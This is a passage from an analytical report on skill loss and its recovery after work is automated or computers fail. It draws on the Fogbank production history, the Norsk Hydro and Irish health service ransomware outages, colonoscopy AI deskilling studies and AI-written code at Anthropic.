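Something similar could happen at the benefits agency. Suppose its caseworkers used to telephone employers about missing dates, and often learned on those calls that a dismissal was in dispute. The handbook might tell their successors to get the dates, which they could do faster with an online form. They would then be following the handbook exactly, but would miss the disputes.

Better records are still worth having, since NNSA's staff relied on the records they could find. But an organization also needs people who carry out the process and notice when the results change. In its magazine, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) describes both a research centre that helps preserve its knowledge and changes in how it teaches weapons work.

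### The argument that weapons can be uninvented

In 1995, five years before NNSA began planning the W76 work, MacKenzie and Spinardi's *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* argued that a country could lose the ability to build nuclear weapons. They drew on the history of how the weapons spread and on designers' recollections, which suggested that tacit knowledge was crucial to building them.

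An article in The Independent illustrated the point with the wartime Manhattan Project. The project's physicists at first expected designing the bomb to be the easy part. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because the work there would be too simple. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them for engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated.

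If much of what weapons designers learn is never written down, it survives only while they can pass it on. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if design work stopped and no new generation learned it, nuclear weapons would, in an important but qualified sense, have been uninvented. Building them again would be closer to reinventing them than to copying them. MacKenzie and Spinardi also thought a nuclear test ban could cause some of this loss, even without disarmament.

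The main reply is that reinventing something is much easier than inventing it. People who start again know that it can be done, have some of the old documents, and may have better tools than the original makers. MacKenzie and Spinardi partly allow for this by calling the loss qualified. The Fogbank case supports the reply, since NNSA did recover the process. Computer models had also improved enough by 2007 to make the substitute a realistic option, so NNSA no longer depended entirely on recovering the old method. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* goes further and infers from the Los Alamos article that NNSA only had to give the work some emphasis. That understates the difficulty of an effort that began in 2000, failed in 2007 and succeeded only in 2008.

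Fogbank is also a much easier case than the one MacKenzie and Spinardi had in mind. NNSA had lost the makers of one material, but its laboratories still employed people who understood warheads and could help when production failed. A country that had disarmed decades earlier might have lost those experts too.

For supporters of disarmament, a loss that is hard to reverse is an advantage. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, counts the erosion of tacit knowledge among the ways to make disarmament as irreversible as possible, along with breaking up the institutions and materials of the weapons complex and changing how people think about the weapons. These other measures would hardly be necessary if lost know-how were enough to prevent a return to nuclear weapons.

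### Lost knowledge or poor management?

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009) reproduces a statement in which NNSA rejected the popular version of the story, saying it "did not lose the recipe for Fogbank or forget how to produce it". NNSA said its difficulties were to be expected when starting production of a complex material in a new plant, but conceded that the departure of experienced staff had complicated the work. Its own laboratory was less guarded, titling its article "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained".

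The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American arms control group, took the GAO report as evidence that poor planning and managerial incompetence mattered at least as much as the lack of trained workers or modern facilities (*More Fog on FOGBANK*, 2009).

Most participants in this dispute had a stake in its outcome. Six senators were asking for a ten-year plan to fund the weapons complex, and Nuclear Watch New Mexico says that people had used Fogbank to argue for a new generation of warheads. Both arguments were stronger if knowledge had been lost. Opponents who thought the existing programme was adequate had reason to blame bad management instead. NNSA had reason to deny that it had lost any knowledge. GAO had no comparable stake, but its auditors were looking for management failures and were likely to find some.

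NNSA is right that an attempt to make a difficult material can fail even when nobody has forgotten anything. At about the same time, it spent $11 million trying to develop a new material for another weapon, the B61 bomb, and could not make one that met the requirements. Forgetting can't explain that failure, because the material was new. NNSA instead reused the original material, some of it taken from bombs it was dismantling.

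The dates help separate the two explanations. The Center reports that NNSA had been producing Fogbank successfully since spring 2008. In the table, the planned date for usable Fogbank is the plant's planned opening date plus the two years NNSA had allowed for relearning.

| Step | Planned | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| New plant opens | March 2005 | About March 2006 |
| Plant makes usable Fogbank | About March 2007 | Spring 2008 |
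| First refurbished warhead | September 2007 | September 2008 |

Every step came about a year late. Once the plant opened, relearning how to make Fogbank took roughly the two years NNSA had predicted, despite the surprise about the impurity. GAO observed that the plant's late opening matched the programme's delay almost exactly. This isn't conclusive, since the work might have taken longer without the emergency effort, or less time if the pilot plant had kept its funding. But it suggests that the delay came mostly from management.

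NNSA had to relearn the process because the knowledge had been lost. It is harder to tell how much of the two years was due to that loss, because even experienced makers would have needed time to get a new plant working. It would help to know how long the original plant took to reach steady production in the 1970s, but none of these accounts includes that figure.

The strong reading of the argument therefore fails here too, because NNSA made the material again even though hardly anyone who knew the process was left, the plant was gone and the records were poor. The weaker reading, in which managers keep putting off the rebuilding, fits better. NNSA had identified the risk and set a deadline, but it still took money away from the pilot plant and put off work on the substitute until production had failed. It may face the same problem again. The War Zone reports that in March 2020 Allison Bawden,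 a GAO official, cited Fogbank when she warned Congress that future warheads would need explosives, some of which NNSA had not made at scale since 1993.

### If a machine had taken over

No machine made Fogbank after 1989, so NNSA had to keep trying when the first batches failed. The benefits agency could give up and leave its AI system on. If NNSA postponed the work with no machine to fall back on, an agency that has one will probably find it easier to postpone.

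If an automated plant had still been making Fogbank, NNSA's staff might also have relearned the process faster. They could have compared the plant's product with their own at every stage and might have found the impurity much sooner.

But a machine's output can have unnoticed features that people depend on. The agency's AI system might, for example, always list an applicant's previous employers in the same order, and the fraud team might have built its checks around that order. Caseworkers who took over could then decide every claim correctly and still disrupt the fraud checks without knowing why. If the agency ran both methods side by side for some months, it might find such problems before it switched the system off.

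## Norsk Hydro and hospitals: manual work after cyberattacks

A cyberattack can force an organization back to manual work without warning, whereas NNSA knew for years that it would have to make Fogbank again. In a ransomware attack, criminals encrypt an organization's files and demand payment for the key. The organization often switches off its other computers to stop the damage spreading, and staff have to work without them. This happened to the Norwegian aluminium producer Norsk Hydro in 2019 and to Ireland's public health service in 2021. Both kept most of their work going, but they relied on people who remembered older methods, and the Irish staff had to keep up emergency arrangements for months.

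### What Hydro lost overnight

The attack on Norsk Hydro began around midnight on 19 March 2019. According to BloombergQuint's *How to Survive a Ransomware Attack Without Paying The Ransom*, two hours passed before a worker in Hungary noticed and took the company's whole network offline. By then the attackers had disabled 500 servers and 2,700 PCs. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022) gives a much higher figure of more than 20,000 systems at 160 sites, which may include machines that Hydro only had to switch off and check. About 35,000 employees in 40 countries lost access to the network. Hydro refused to pay the ransom and rebuilt its systems from backups, but three weeks later it had only four working PCs in the United States.

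The ransomware did not directly affect the systems that control the machinery, so Hydro's announcement that plants had switched to "manual operation" could mean two things. In some places, workers operated machines by hand that computers normally ran. In others, the machines ran as usual and people did the work of the office systems around them, such as finding an order and taking it to the shop floor. Most of the published examples are of the second kind.

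### Why smelters kept going and extrusion plants stopped

Four of Hydro's five divisions were producing at normal capacity by 27 March, although with manual workarounds, according to *Update on cyber attack March 27*. The power stations escaped the attack because Norwegian rules require their systems to be separate from the company's other computers. The smelters, which make the raw metal, kept running with more manual work. Hydro (2019) announced on the first day that the fifth division, Extruded Solutions, had to stop production at several plants because they could not connect to their production systems.

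A smelter produces large quantities of metal in a few standard forms, so its workers can mostly repeat the previous day's work. An extrusion plant makes parts to order. Workers heat a cylinder of aluminium and push it through a die, a heavy disc with a shaped hole, to make parts for products such as window frames. Hydro had more than 50,000 dies, and workers relied on software to know which one to take off the shelf. In BusinessLIVE's *Norsk Hydro cyberattack highlights the crucial role of technology* (2019), the chief financial officer, Eivind Kallevik, said the critical problem was finding each customer's order and the recipe for making it.

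Technicians at Hydro's largest aluminium plant, in Cressona, Pennsylvania, did not know what to make, so employees telephoned customers and asked them to resend their orders. The plant's manager, Michael Hammer, found some old computers in storage and used them to print the orders. Salespeople, who could not do their own jobs without computers, put on safety gear and carried the printouts to the workers.

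A plant in Lichtervelde, Belgium, avoided most of this. Its sales manager distrusted the IT system and printed every order each Monday morning for a ring binder, and the attack came early on a Tuesday. In the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Ransomware taught key lessons*, Halvor Molland, Hydro's head of communications, said the factory could operate as normal. Its staff had lost their computers too, which suggests that the other plants stopped more because they lacked their orders than because their workers lacked skill. But this is only one plant, and its welded tubes may have been easier to make by hand than other products.

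Some older skills had also survived. Hydro's *Employees find creative solutions in response to cyber-attack* describes technical staff in Britain who drew plans with pencils and rulers and faxed them to customers.

### The recovery and its cost

Reuters' *Hydro products unit running at 50 percent after cyber attack* (2019) gives the division's output two days after the attack. The later figures in the table come from Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 26* (2019) and *Update on cyber attack March 28* (2019), Argus Media's *Outage at Hydro Norwegian aluminium plant*, and BreachExchange's *Norsk Hydro's production near normal after cyber attack*. Building Systems, the unit that makes profiles for buildings, took the longest to restart.

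| Date in 2019 | Other extrusion units | Building Systems |
|---|---|---|
| 21 March | 50% for the whole division | 50% for the whole division |
| 26 March | 70–80% | Almost at a standstill |
| 28 March | 80–85% | 40–50% |
| About 1 April | 85% | About 60% |
| About 5 April | About 90% | About 75% |

Hydro recovered quickly, but these figures do not show how fast people relearned manual work. The company was restoring its computers over the same weeks, and the figures do not show how much of the increase came from each. They also leave out the labour required. Kallevik said on the first day that Hydro had drafted in more staff for the manual work, according to Computer Weekly's *Norsk Hydro confirms ransomware attack*. Records of hours worked, like those Benkard had for Lockheed, would show how much more labour each tonne took.

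Hydro reported that operations were largely back to normal at the end of June. In September, the plant at Magnor in Norway still had not recovered its own production software and was using a copy from a similar plant in Denmark, with all the text in Danish.

Hydro initially estimated the cost of the first week at 300 to 350 million kroner. Its estimate for the whole second quarter was lower, at 250 to 300 million, so a large part of the damage came in the first days. Hydro later put the total at around 800 million kroner, or roughly $90 million at the spring 2019 exchange rate. These figures do not separate the cost of lost skill from the cost of lost data.

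### What the retirees knew

The best evidence of lost skill at Hydro comes from Molland. He said Hydro had automated some machines so thoroughly that nobody in the workforce had experience of running them by hand, and that retired workers came back to offer their expertise. If he is right, those plants had lost skills, the loss stayed hidden while the automation worked, and Hydro made up for it with people from outside its workforce. Hydro had also lost some of the equipment for manual work. Molland said it had removed "a few too many buttons" and that it made sense to put some manual controls back.

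Other accounts describe the retirees' work differently. BloombergQuint reports that pensioners who lived near the Magnor plant helped to print and sort orders. Briggs's *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency* describes them as familiar with the old paper system. Jeffries and colleagues say that staff pulled manuals out of filing cabinets and called in retired employees, but their source is a Hydro video about Magnor. These accounts could all be true, since retirees may have done different work at different plants. But the main evidence that current staff could not run the machines is still one executive's recollection, and Molland himself thought newspapers exaggerated when they said pensioners had saved Hydro.

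None of these accounts records how many retirees came back or how long they stayed. Volunteering for a few weeks in an emergency is a smaller commitment than returning to work for a year. A company can also count on retirees only while enough of them are fit and live nearby, and while its machines still resemble the ones they used. The Navigation Foundation's reserve of celestial navigators, for example, ended when its members died.

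### Ireland's hospitals without computers

On 14 May 2021 criminals attacked the computer systems of the Health Service Executive, which runs Ireland's public health service. It employed more than 130,000 people directly and indirectly, at about 4,000 locations including 54 acute hospitals. Managers switched off all its computer systems, so staff lost patient records, laboratory systems, email and networked telephones at once. Recovery took more than four months. For *A resilient workforce* (2023), Moore, Khurshid and colleagues held focus groups in autumn 2021 with 36 staff from some of the worst affected services.

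Services that still kept paper records hardly noticed the attack, but hospitals and maternity units that relied entirely on electronic records had to treat patients without knowing their medical history. Staff designed paper forms, set up Gmail accounts and used their own phones. They did not know who was due to attend, so they publicly asked patients to ring before coming in. They also postponed low-risk patients' appointments.

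The radiotherapy department had to stop treating patients, and at first it could not identify them to cancel their appointments. Staff still knew how to give radiotherapy, but they could not do it without the computers. Some tasks have no manual method, however skilled the staff are. The health service arranged for private hospitals, whose systems still worked, to treat its cancer patients.

Moving these patients meant replanning their treatment. *A National Cyberattack Affecting Radiation Therapy* reports that staff spent days recovering the necessary information, and that no patient had to accept a simpler planning technique than doctors had intended. Moore and colleagues heard that clinicians reconstructed some very high-dose treatments from memory. One clinician said months later that they still woke at four in the morning in a cold sweat.

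### Staff who had never worked on paper

Many of the Irish staff had always worked with computers and had never kept records on paper, so more experienced colleagues had to teach them. Moore and colleagues credit these older staff with keeping the risks to patients down. However, the health service commissioned the study, which relies on staff members' accounts of their own response and does not report how many people needed teaching.

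A trauma centre had the same difficulty after a ransomware attack. *Media Framing and Portrayals of Ransomware Impacts on Informatics, Employees, and Patients* summarizes a survey there by Zhao and colleagues. Surgical residents found it hard to adapt to manual processes even though they were good with digital ones, and senior surgeons had to put extra effort into teaching them.

These are fairly mild cases of never-skilling. The residents could still treat patients, and the Irish staff learned to keep paper records while their services were running. By contrast, AccComp's accountants needed about two years to learn their task. The hospitals were also lucky that the people who remembered paper were still at work. If hospitals stay digital for another 20 years, most of those teachers will have retired, and a hospital might have to look for them outside its staff, as Hydro did.

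### Delays, errors and deaths

Moore and colleagues found no evidence that care in the immediate aftermath had harmed patients, but some harm could have gone unrecorded. Staff said that records from the period had gaps and that they had no procedure for finding all the patients they had failed to see.

Studies of other attacks are more worrying. Straw, Kumar and colleagues (2026) reviewed 59 studies in *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*. One study of ransomware attacks in the United States between 2016 and 2021 estimated that deaths in hospital rose by 34 to 38 percent while the systems were down. It estimated that the attacks caused 69 to 76 deaths in that period among patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. Another reported that outpatient visits for cancer care fell by 41 percent immediately after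 an attack. Laboratory staff also described more specimens with the wrong name or case number. The review includes five Irish cancer patients whose radiotherapy was interrupted, which can give tumour cells time to multiply.

Doctors who can't see a scan may make a worse decision however well they work with paper records, so these results don't measure lost skill. They do affect what counts as taking back a function, because the hospitals resumed most tasks within days but often did them less well than before.

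### From days to months

An organization can get through a short outage by relying on things that don't last, such as recent data. Some Irish services had backups, but these held only basic patient details from the last 7 to 15 days and soon became irrelevant. The binder at Lichtervelde was less than a day old when the attack came. Two months later it would have been useless unless somebody had updated it by hand.

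Staffing also limits how long manual work can last. Clinicians in Ireland worked 16-hour days after four waves of COVID-19, and study participants said that sick leave had soared and that they feared many colleagues would leave. Hydro's employees worked overtime and weekends. Cressona could spare its salespeople only because their normal work had stopped, and a company can't do without sales for long. On 5 April, when production was close to normal, Claims Journal (2019) reported delays to billing and invoicing.

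Postponed work also has to be done eventually. A patient at low risk can usually wait a week, but may no longer be at low risk after four months. Records have to be caught up too. When a hospital in Neuss, Germany, switched off its systems in 2016, it lost only a few hours of data, but according to *Cybersecurity of Hospitals* it then had a backlog of handwritten notes to enter, and its spokesperson expected that returning to normal would take a few months.

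Suppose the benefits agency receives 4,000 claims a week, its AI system fails, and its staff decide 3,000 a week by working overtime. After one week, the backlog is 1,000 claims, which is a minor problem. If the staff keep up this pace for four weeks, then tire and decide only 2,000 a week, the backlog after 16 weeks is 28,000 claims, or seven weeks' worth. In an outage, the agency could leave these claims for the AI system to clear when it came back, but if the agency meant to do without the system for good, its caseworkers would have to clear them on top of deciding new claims.

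Sustained manual work may not have to be as hard as the Irish experience suggests. The health service expected the outage to be much shorter than it was, so it had little reason to hire people or design a proper paper system. An agency that planned to take back a function could do both before switching off the automated system. It would also keep its email, telephones and records, which the Irish staff lost.

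### What a drill could measure

Hospitals could learn some of this in advance by practising. *When all computers shut down*, a study of an attack on an Israeli hospital, recommends simulating a shutdown. It also found that restoring patient records and imaging did the most to bring work back to normal, so practice would help staff cope, but they would still depend on the computers. Jeffries and colleagues also advise industrial companies to train people in manual operation.

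Good measurements of such drills seem to be scarce. *Insights From a Clinically Orientated Workshop on Health Care Cybersecurity* reports on exercises in which clinicians talked through imaginary failures. They described the chaos of moving to paper prescribing at night, without clear leadership or an agreed procedure. The exercises identified a gap in planning, but nobody had to write a prescription, so they could not measure how many prescriptions clinicians would get wrong. A practical drill lasting one shift could measure that, though not fatigue or a growing backlog. A benefits agency could run a longer drill more safely than a hospital could, by having one office decide its claims without the AI system for three months.

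It would also test whether staff can still make the decisions themselves, which these cyberattacks mostly did not test. The computers at Hydro and in the Irish hospitals mainly stored information and passed it on. Doctors had been making their own diagnoses before the attack, so they still had the skill when the computers went down. The agency's caseworkers would have to find the files and also make decisions that the AI system had been making for them.

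## AI in colonoscopy and in programming

AI tools that search for growths in the bowel or write software do part of the skilled work, unlike the computers that failed at Hydro and in the Irish hospitals. Researchers have tested how well doctors who already had the skill and software developers who were still learning work without such tools after using them. The results for the doctors conflict. The developers learned less when they used AI, but that finding comes from one small experiment.

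### How AI helps with a colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible tube with a camera through the patient's large bowel, then slowly withdraws it while searching the bowel wall on a screen. The doctor is mainly looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI analyses the video live and marks anything that looks like a growth. The doctor still steers the tube, judges whether the AI is right and removes the growth, so the hospital has delegated only part of the search.

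The usual measure of how well a doctor searches is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Finding more than one in the same patient does not raise the rate. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. But the rate also depends on the patients, because older people and men have more adenomas.

### The fall in detection at four Polish centres

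Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a trial. After that, the AI switched on or off automatically depending on the date of the appointment. The researchers compared non-AI colonoscopies from the three months before its introduction with non-AI colonoscopies from the three months after. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after AI was introduced, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

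The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of almost 28 years' experience. Before they started using AI, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 percent. After they started, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients on days without AI, or 22.4 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true change could be small or very large. The rate fell at all four centres.

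The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, averaging 0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after. They found six cancers before and eight after. These numbers are too small to rule out a change, but they suggest that the doctors mostly missed less dangerous growths.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only this one study. The study's results are therefore very influential in discussions of medical AI, and several people have questioned them.

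### Different patients, or less careful doctors?

Nobody randomly assigned the doctors to work with or without AI, so another change that winter could explain the fall. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382. He suggested that the heavier workload may have left doctors rushed or tired.

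Budzyń and colleagues listed this increase among their study's limitations, but their explanation for it makes overwork less likely. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies, so the doctors may have been doing more of these and fewer screening examinations, with little change in total workload.

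The suspension could still have changed which patients they saw. Among patients examined without AI, the median age fell from 62 to 59, which would tend to lower the detection rate, while the share of men rose from 38 to 45 percent, which would tend to raise it. When the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 percent lower after AI came into use. But they adjusted for age only by whether patients were under 60, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. The adjustment may therefore have missed differences in how likely patients were to have adenomas.

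The examinations with AI give another reason to suspect that the mix of patients changed. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, below the 28.4 percent they had found before AI was introduced. Having patients with fewer adenomas could lower detection rates both with and without AI, but so could doctors becoming less careful in all their examinations. After adjustment, the difference between the AI-assisted examinations and the earlier ones was not statistically significant, so this comparison can't settle the question.

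The fall was also uneven. The rate for the five female doctors fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent and the rate for the 14 male doctors from 25.2 to 22.4, so the women account for about two-thirds of the overall fall. Part of this may be regression to the mean, in which a group that does unusually well in one period does less well in the next. That could explain why some doctors' rates fell further than others, but not why the average fell, unless the centres as a whole had an unusually good autumn.

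Budzyń and colleagues argue that the doctors in their study were too experienced for factors other than AI to have changed their skills much in a few months. But that experience also makes it less likely that AI eroded their skills. Osmani doubts that people with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead.

The doctors also had plenty of recent practice without AI, including the 648 examinations in the study. If the fall was real, lapses in attention seem a better explanation than forgetting. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during a colonoscopy when they used AI. A doctor who is used to waiting for the AI's marks may search less thoroughly on a day without them. This would be an easier problem than lost skill for a hospital that wanted to stop using AI, because doctors can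 change a habit faster than they can relearn a skill.

In a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call the change "skill reallocation", meaning that doctors practise less of what the tool does reliably and give more attention to other parts of the examination. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is off or wrong. They recommend regular work with the AI switched off and separate records of performance with and without it. The Polish centres already switched the AI off on many days, so if the study is right, time without AI may not be enough unless doctors also get feedback on what they miss.

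In a reply published with the letter from van de Sande and colleagues, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori said they had designed the study to generate hypotheses rather than reach definitive conclusions. They called for rigorous trials to test whether the effect is real.

### Norwegian doctors after the AI was removed

The Norwegian study *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026) is closer to a test of taking back a function, because it measured what happened after doctors stopped using AI altogether. It followed 13 doctors at three clinics. Each aimed to perform at least 100 colonoscopies before using AI, 100 with it and 100 after its removal. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

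Seven of the doctors were relatively inexperienced, having performed 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies before the study. The other six had performed more than 1,000. The table shows the share of 5,013 examinations in which the doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more. Norway's quality registry uses this measure because it doesn't require a laboratory to confirm that a growth is an adenoma.

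| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more growths while they had AI. After the AI was removed, neither group did significantly worse than before they had used it. Three of the six experienced doctors had lower detection rates at the end than at the start and three had higher ones, which chance alone could produce.

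This is better news for a hospital that wants to stop using AI, but it contradicts the Polish result less directly than it seems to. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error puts the rate after the AI was removed between about 23 and 31 percent, and 23 percent would be a large fall. The AI also made no clear difference to these doctors while they had it, so they may never have relied on it much.

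The two studies also measured different growths. A doctor who began to miss very small adenomas would have a lower detection rate in the Polish study but not in the Norwegian one. So both results could be right, especially since the Polish doctors still found as many advanced adenomas as before.

Pedersen and colleagues also suggest that any harmful effect of AI might wear off once the AI is gone. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, but the Norwegians had stopped using it. A brief dip in performance just after removal might even have occurred in Norway without showing up in the average of 100 or more examinations.

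The results for the inexperienced doctors are harder to interpret. On average, about 17 months passed between their examinations before AI and those after its removal, and they would normally have improved in that time. AI could have slowed their learning without making them worse than when they started. Three of them also performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

### Three years in Japan

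Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied one Japanese centre from 2021 to 2023. The centre put AI in half its examination rooms, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. After matching 4,712 patients, the researchers found no decline over time in adenoma detection in examinations without AI. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before the AI was installed improved even when working without it.

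Three years is long enough for a slow decline to appear, but also long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial published with the study, calls the result reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the AI. The editorial also wrongly says that the fall in Poland was greatest among less experienced doctors, when all 19 were experienced.

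Doctors working without AI found invasive cancers in 1.8 percent of patients, compared with 0.7 percent for doctors using it. In their *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the Japanese researchers said AI was unlikely to have affected whether doctors saw these cancers, because they averaged about two centimetres across. They thought unmeasured differences between the patients were a more likely explanation. Such differences could also have affected the adenoma rates.

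These studies give weak evidence that experienced doctors find fewer adenomas without AI once they are used to having it, and somewhat better evidence that doctors who stop using it can perform at about their former standard. But nobody tested doctors who had gone years without searching for adenomas themselves.

### Comparing AI with people who have come to rely on it

Many randomized trials have found that doctors detect more adenomas with AI than without it. Budzyń and colleagues point out that such trials may exaggerate the benefit if using AI on some days makes the doctors do worse than usual on the days without it. In the Polish data, AI seemed to raise detection from 22.4 to 25.3 percent, but detection had been above 25.3 percent before the centres had AI.

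The benefits agency could make this mistake when deciding whether to take back its claims work. If it tested its AI system against caseworkers who were out of practice, the system might look much better than people. The agency should also ask how good its caseworkers could become with practice.

A large American study suggests that this problem doesn't explain all the benefit of AI in colonoscopy. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports on a comparison of 42 veterans' health facilities that received AI with 97 that did not. Detection rose from 50.7 to 54.9 percent at the facilities that received AI and fell slightly at the others. The 50.7 percent rate was measured before those facilities had AI, so reliance on AI can't have lowered it. But the study does not show how well the doctors would have done if the AI had then been taken away.

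### Developers who learned with AI

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes an experiment in which Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 software developers to do a task that involved learning something new, with or without AI. They then tested everyone without it. Those who had used AI scored 17 percent lower and had not finished the task significantly faster.

The difference was about three-quarters of a standard deviation. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average AI user would have scored below about 77 percent of the people who had worked without AI. That is a large effect for a single task, but the estimate is imprecise because the study had only 52 people. The study assigned AI at random, so its result is much better evidence of cause and effect than the before-and-after comparison in Poland.

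How people used the AI also seems to have mattered. Developers who delegated the work to it scored lowest, so those who did more of the work themselves apparently learned more. But Shen and Tamkin did not assign developers to delegate or not. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), which gives the number of participants as 64 rather than 52, classifies how people used AI as only observed. Less able or less interested developers may have been more likely to delegate, and they might have scored badly anyway. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning some learners to ask the AI only for explanations and others to ask it for finished code.

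Unlike the Polish doctors, who already had a skill to lose, the developers in Shen and Tamkin's study were tested on material they were only just learning. Theirs is a case of never-skilling rather than deskilling, and they resemble the benefits agency's newcomers more than its long-serving caseworkers.

AI does not always prevent people from learning. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors who had trained with and without AI, and found that AI improved the quality of trainees' later colonoscopies. The study covered only six doctors and used existing records. An editorial that Calafiore quotes warns instead that AI may be a crutch for trainees and hide their lack of skill until somebody removes the AI.

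The type of help may explain some of the difference. A trainee who sees a mark on the screen still has to look at the growth and decide what it is, and may learn to recognize the next one. A developer who receives a finished program can use it without understanding how it works. If so, a tool that draws attention to something would harm learning less than one that completes the task, but none of these studies compared the two directly.

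### How much code AI now writes

Some software companies have already delegated most of their programming. The AI company Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its model, Claude, wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. One employee had not personally written any code for about five months. These figures come from Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that its model is useful.

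Other companies have reported lower shares. Fortune (2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive gave a figure of about 30 percent in April 2025, and cites a study that found AI wrote about 29 percent of a type of Python code published in the United States. Those figures are older than Anthropic's and measure different things, so they don't show how far other companies are behind Anthropic now.

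The share of code written by AI does not measure how much skill engineers have lost. Anthropic's engineers still set goals for Claude and review its work, which probably keeps some of their knowledge fresh, much as airline pilots may stay in practice by following what the computer does. But AI is taking over some of the reviewing too, and an automated reviewer now reads each proposed change. Staff also correct Claude or take over from it less often than they did a year ago. One employee described days when everything breaks and "I don't understand why".

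Anthropic could not easily go back to writing its code by hand, even if its engineers had forgotten nothing. Its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this overstates the productivity gain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that people produced about four times as much with AI as without it. On that estimate, the same staff would produce about a quarter as much if they lost the AI, and less if their skills had declined. A company that depended on the extra output would have to hire many more engineers or do less.

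An outage of an AI coding tool could help distinguish lost skill from lost speed, but only if the company kept the right records. A drop in output during a short outage is weak evidence of what engineers can still do, because they can get through a few hours by attending meetings or postponing difficult work. A company would learn more by having some engineers fix comparable software faults without AI for several weeks, then comparing their times and mistakes with records from before it adopted AI. The test would also need to include code written by AI, since the engineers would have to maintain that code if the company stopped using AI.

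### Individuals over months, institutions over years

These studies all measured individuals. Shen and Tamkin tested developers on one task, and the Polish comparison covered about three months before and three months after AI was introduced. The Japanese study lasted three years, but its doctors kept working without AI throughout. An organization that has delegated a whole task for five years also loses people, lets its procedures go out of date and stops training newcomers.

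The colonoscopy studies' designs exclude some of these losses. Budzyń and colleagues left out doctors who did not perform examinations both before and after the AI arrived, and Pedersen and colleagues included only doctors who took part in all three phases. The Japanese researchers left out examinations by novices. These choices are sensible for a study of how AI affects an individual doctor, because they avoid confusing a change in staff with a change in skill. But departures caused at least half of the forgetting among Mississippi's ambulance crews, and a study of only the people who stay cannot detect forgetting caused by departures.

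The Polish doctors also had much more practice than the agency's caseworkers would. They already examined patients without AI on some days, and could go back to doing so the next day. If they found fewer adenomas even under these favourable conditions, the agency should expect its caseworkers to do worse than they once did. The agency could infer very little about how its caseworkers would perform if the doctors lost no skill.

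## How fast capacity decayed and what rebuilding took

In the cases so far, individuals lost skill over months and organizations lost capacity over years. Once people had what they needed to start rebuilding, the work took between a few weeks and about two years, but getting what they needed sometimes took several more years. In the table, "unknown" means that the accounts of a case don't give the figure.

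| Case | Time without practice | Lost | Survived | Outside reservoir | Time and cost to restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Navy, celestial navigation | About 5 years without navigators' training, about 10 for junior officers | Courses; skill among junior officers | Written method, tables, sextants, older navigators | Merchant Marine Academy | Navigators' course back in 2011, longer quartermasters' course by 2019; cost unknown |
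| Airline pilots | No break from flying; unknown for beacon navigation | Some precision; keeping track of position; diagnosing faults | Basic control of the aircraft | Hardly needed, since airlines kept training | Unknown |
| AccComp, fixed assets | 7 years | Most knowledge of the task; its one expert | Old program's records, a few staff trained earlier | Vendor's consultants | About 2 years; cost unknown |
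| Lockheed TriStar | Never stopped, but output slumped | Up to 39% of experience a year, by Benkard's estimate | Plant, remaining workers | Laid-off workers | Unknown |
| Fogbank | 11 years before pilot work, 19 before usable material | Plant, almost all the makers, the effect of an impurity | Pilot plant, some records, warhead experts | Very few retired makers | About 2 years after the new plant opened, 8 from first planning; $69 million over budget, full cost unknown |
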